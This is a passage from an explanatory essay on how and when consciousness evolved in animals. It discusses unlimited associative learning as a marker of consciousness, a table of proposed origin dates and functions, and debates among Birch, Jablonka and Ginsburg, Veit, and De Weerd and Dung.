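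People and crows last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. In a statement from the University of Tübingen, *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time*, Nieder says that conscious perception might go back to that ancestor or might have evolved separately in the two lineages. Crows and people would give biologists two independent cases to compare only if conscious perception evolved separately.

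### Which animals can learn almost anything?

Ginsburg and Jablonka use unlimited associative learning, a form of open-ended learning, as a marker of consciousness. Birch and colleagues report the conjecture that most vertebrates have it, along with some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, and coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes can also learn by association, but probably in too limited a way to qualify. Biologists have done little research on many species of mollusc and worm, so this kind of learning may be more common.

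The evidence is weaker than the list suggests. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have each shown several of the required abilities, but Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested them all together. Bees and flies can learn unfamiliar combinations of visual features, but the evidence that they can learn chains of associations comes from experiments with smells. They may use a separate mechanism for each kind of learning, with neither mechanism open-ended enough. It is also hard to show that they can connect a smell with something that happens after it has gone, because some of the smell may still be there when the event happens.

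Birch and colleagues reply that these abilities depend on one another in natural conditions. For example, an animal that compares two complicated patterns has to remember one while it examines the other. An animal that has some of the abilities is therefore more likely to have the rest, but it would be better to test them together.

The octopus is a disputed case. In one experiment, octopuses learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball but still approached white ones. Supporters of the theory took this as a sign of open-ended learning. *Designing Brains for Pain* points out that other researchers could explain the octopuses' avoidance learning with a simple circuit in which signals flow in one direction. The paper also objects that nobody has shown that open-ended learning requires feeling.

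If the proposed distribution is right, open-ended learning probably evolved more than once. Birch and colleagues suggest separate origins in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. Jablonka and Ginsburg allow that vertebrates and arthropods might have inherited it from a common ancestor, which would leave two origins.

If biologists use such learning to decide which animals are conscious, every animal they count as conscious will be a good learner. So even if such learning evolved independently two or three times, that would not show that consciousness evolved with it each time. To test whether the two go together, biologists need a sign of consciousness that does not depend on learning.

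### How the date changes the job

Knowing when consciousness first appeared would rule out some accounts of its original function. De Weerd and Dung mention proposals that it appeared as early as the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago, or as late as the first humans.

| When consciousness began | What it might first have been for | What animals would already have done without it |
|---|---|---|
| The first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago | Something that even a single cell needs | Nothing, since there were no earlier animals |
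| The Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago | Flexible learning, or comparing different needs | Reflexes and simpler learning |
| Early land vertebrates, about 320 million years ago | Using memories to restrain slow, deliberate actions | Much of what fish do, including learning and weighing risks |
| Early mammals and birds, about 200 million years ago | Having a self that matters | Much of what reptiles do as well |
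| The first humans | Understanding one's own mind and other people's | Everything that other animals do |

Jablonka and Ginsburg favour a Cambrian date for the origin of consciousness. The brain structures that support open-ended learning in vertebrates and arthropods first appear in fossils from that period, and the coleoid cephalopods evolved about 250 million years later, under pressure from predatory fish. They also think that associative learning helped cause the rapid spread of new kinds of animal in the Cambrian, because animals that could learn became better hunters and found new places to live, and their prey had to become better at escaping. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* describes a more ambitious claim in Jablonka and Ginsburg's book, that consciousness itself drove this change.

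If consciousness began with early land vertebrates, fish had been learning for some 200 million years without it, so learning is unlikely to have been its first function. Lacalli's proposal that conscious fear holds an animal back as it crosses a clearing would fit this date better. A late date would not entirely rule out older abilities such as learning, because consciousness might have improved something that animals could already do.

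Open-ended learning can give only the latest possible date for the origin of consciousness, because Birch and colleagues do not claim that animals without such learning are unconscious. The kind of alarm that Newen and Montemayor describe would need much less learning, and Newen says in a Ruhr University Bochum statement, *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025), that this form of consciousness came first.

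Researchers can also agree about an ancient brain structure but disagree about whether it was conscious. According to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Feinberg and Mallatt think that vertebrate consciousness began in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that combines information from several senses, and later moved to the forebrain. On their view, even the lamprey, a jawless fish, has experiences, and consciousness might have evolved to combine the senses. Lacalli thinks fish could already combine the senses without consciousness. He treats the visual map in the fish midbrain as a non-conscious system that was partly replaced when conscious vision evolved later. A fossil skull could show how large the midbrain was, but it couldn't settle this disagreement.

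### Can evolution come first?

De Weerd and Dung think this problem affects any attempt to base a theory of consciousness on evolution. Their main target is the philosopher Walter Veit, who in *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour* (2025) wants researchers to begin with the origins of the simplest experiences rather than with human consciousness.

Veit argues that consciousness evolved to help animals deal with "pathological complexity", roughly the difficulty of choosing between competing ways to survive and reproduce. As bodies and behaviour became more complex in the Cambrian, animals had more options to compare, and Veit thinks good and bad feelings gave them a common scale for doing so. He also points to animals from about 575 million years ago that had fairly complex senses and movements but died out, and suggests they lacked such a scale.

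De Weerd and Dung accept for the sake of argument that Cambrian animals needed a common scale. That need would at most explain why the animals evolved valence (goodness or badness), which might not be felt. Veit concedes that an unconscious system could have done the job, but thinks feelings did it more efficiently and were easier to evolve. De Weerd and Dung answer that he gives no evidence for this, and that evidence from the Cambrian alone could not support it, because we would first have to know what feelings add to unfelt valence.

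Veit also suggests that an animal with rich senses but almost no ability to evaluate things would count against his theory, because it would have sensory experience without good or bad feelings. De Weerd and Dung reply that such an animal might have no experiences at all. Biologists could use its senses and behaviour to test the theory only if they already had another way to tell whether it was conscious.

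Fossil brains of Cambrian arthropods resemble those of modern crabs and spiders, so if modern arthropods are conscious, arthropod consciousness is probably more than 500 million years old. The fossils do not show whether modern arthropods are conscious. Researchers who use a theory to date the origin of consciousness cannot then count that date as evidence for the theory.

Veit's best reply is that researchers who start with people also run a risk, because they might mistake something peculiar to human consciousness for something every conscious animal needs, and so overlook simpler experiences. De Weerd and Dung acknowledge this danger. Researchers also have to interpret human reports, as the dispute over GY shows. But people can at least say when they see something and when they don't, and researchers have no comparable starting point for a Cambrian fish. Evolution is a good source of hypotheses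 about what consciousness is for, but researchers will have to test them mainly on living people and animals.

In their neuroethological proposal, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni suggest a way to combine the two approaches. They assume that consciousness affects behaviour and then ask the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is for and how it evolved. The answers should constrain one another. For example, if a theory links consciousness to selective attention, researchers could record from the relevant parts of the brain while animals look for food or watch for predators, track how the same mechanisms develop in infants, and compare related and distant species.

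Some researchers prefer to study natural behaviour rather than standard laboratory tasks, which often take a lot of training. An animal may fail such a task because it is stressed or because the task means nothing to it. Bees, for instance, will put up with something unpleasant to get a better reward. This trade-off may reveal more about feeling than an artificial memory test does.

Researchers using this approach can drop a proposed function if it fails and try another. But they could keep assuming that consciousness has some function however many proposals failed, so the approach is better suited to comparing possible functions than to finding out whether consciousness has any.

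### When two traits keep appearing together

Suppose biologists found an independent sign of consciousness in crows, octopuses and bees, but not in their relatives with more limited learning. If consciousness had evolved separately in each lineage, the link with learning would be hard to attribute to chance. Consciousness might help the animals learn, but the link could have other explanations.

Consciousness might be a byproduct of any brain organised for flexible learning. Wings evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, and they all make a sound when they beat, but the sound does not keep the animals in the air. Alternatively, a large, well-connected brain might cause both flexible learning and consciousness.

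If researchers found an animal that had open-ended learning but reliably lacked every sign of consciousness, consciousness would probably not be necessary for such learning. Other animals could still use consciousness to learn in this way, just as feathers help birds to fly although bats fly without them.

Comparisons would reveal more if researchers combined them with experiments on individual animals. De Weerd and Dung suggest looking for a brain mechanism that helps with difficult trade-offs and works differently when people are aware of what they perceive. If researchers found counterparts of this mechanism in crows and octopuses, they could disrupt those counterparts and test whether the animals became worse at weighing food against danger. This could show that the mechanism has the same function in distantly related species. Like the experiments on people, however, it would not settle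 the dispute between epiphenomenalists and identity theorists.
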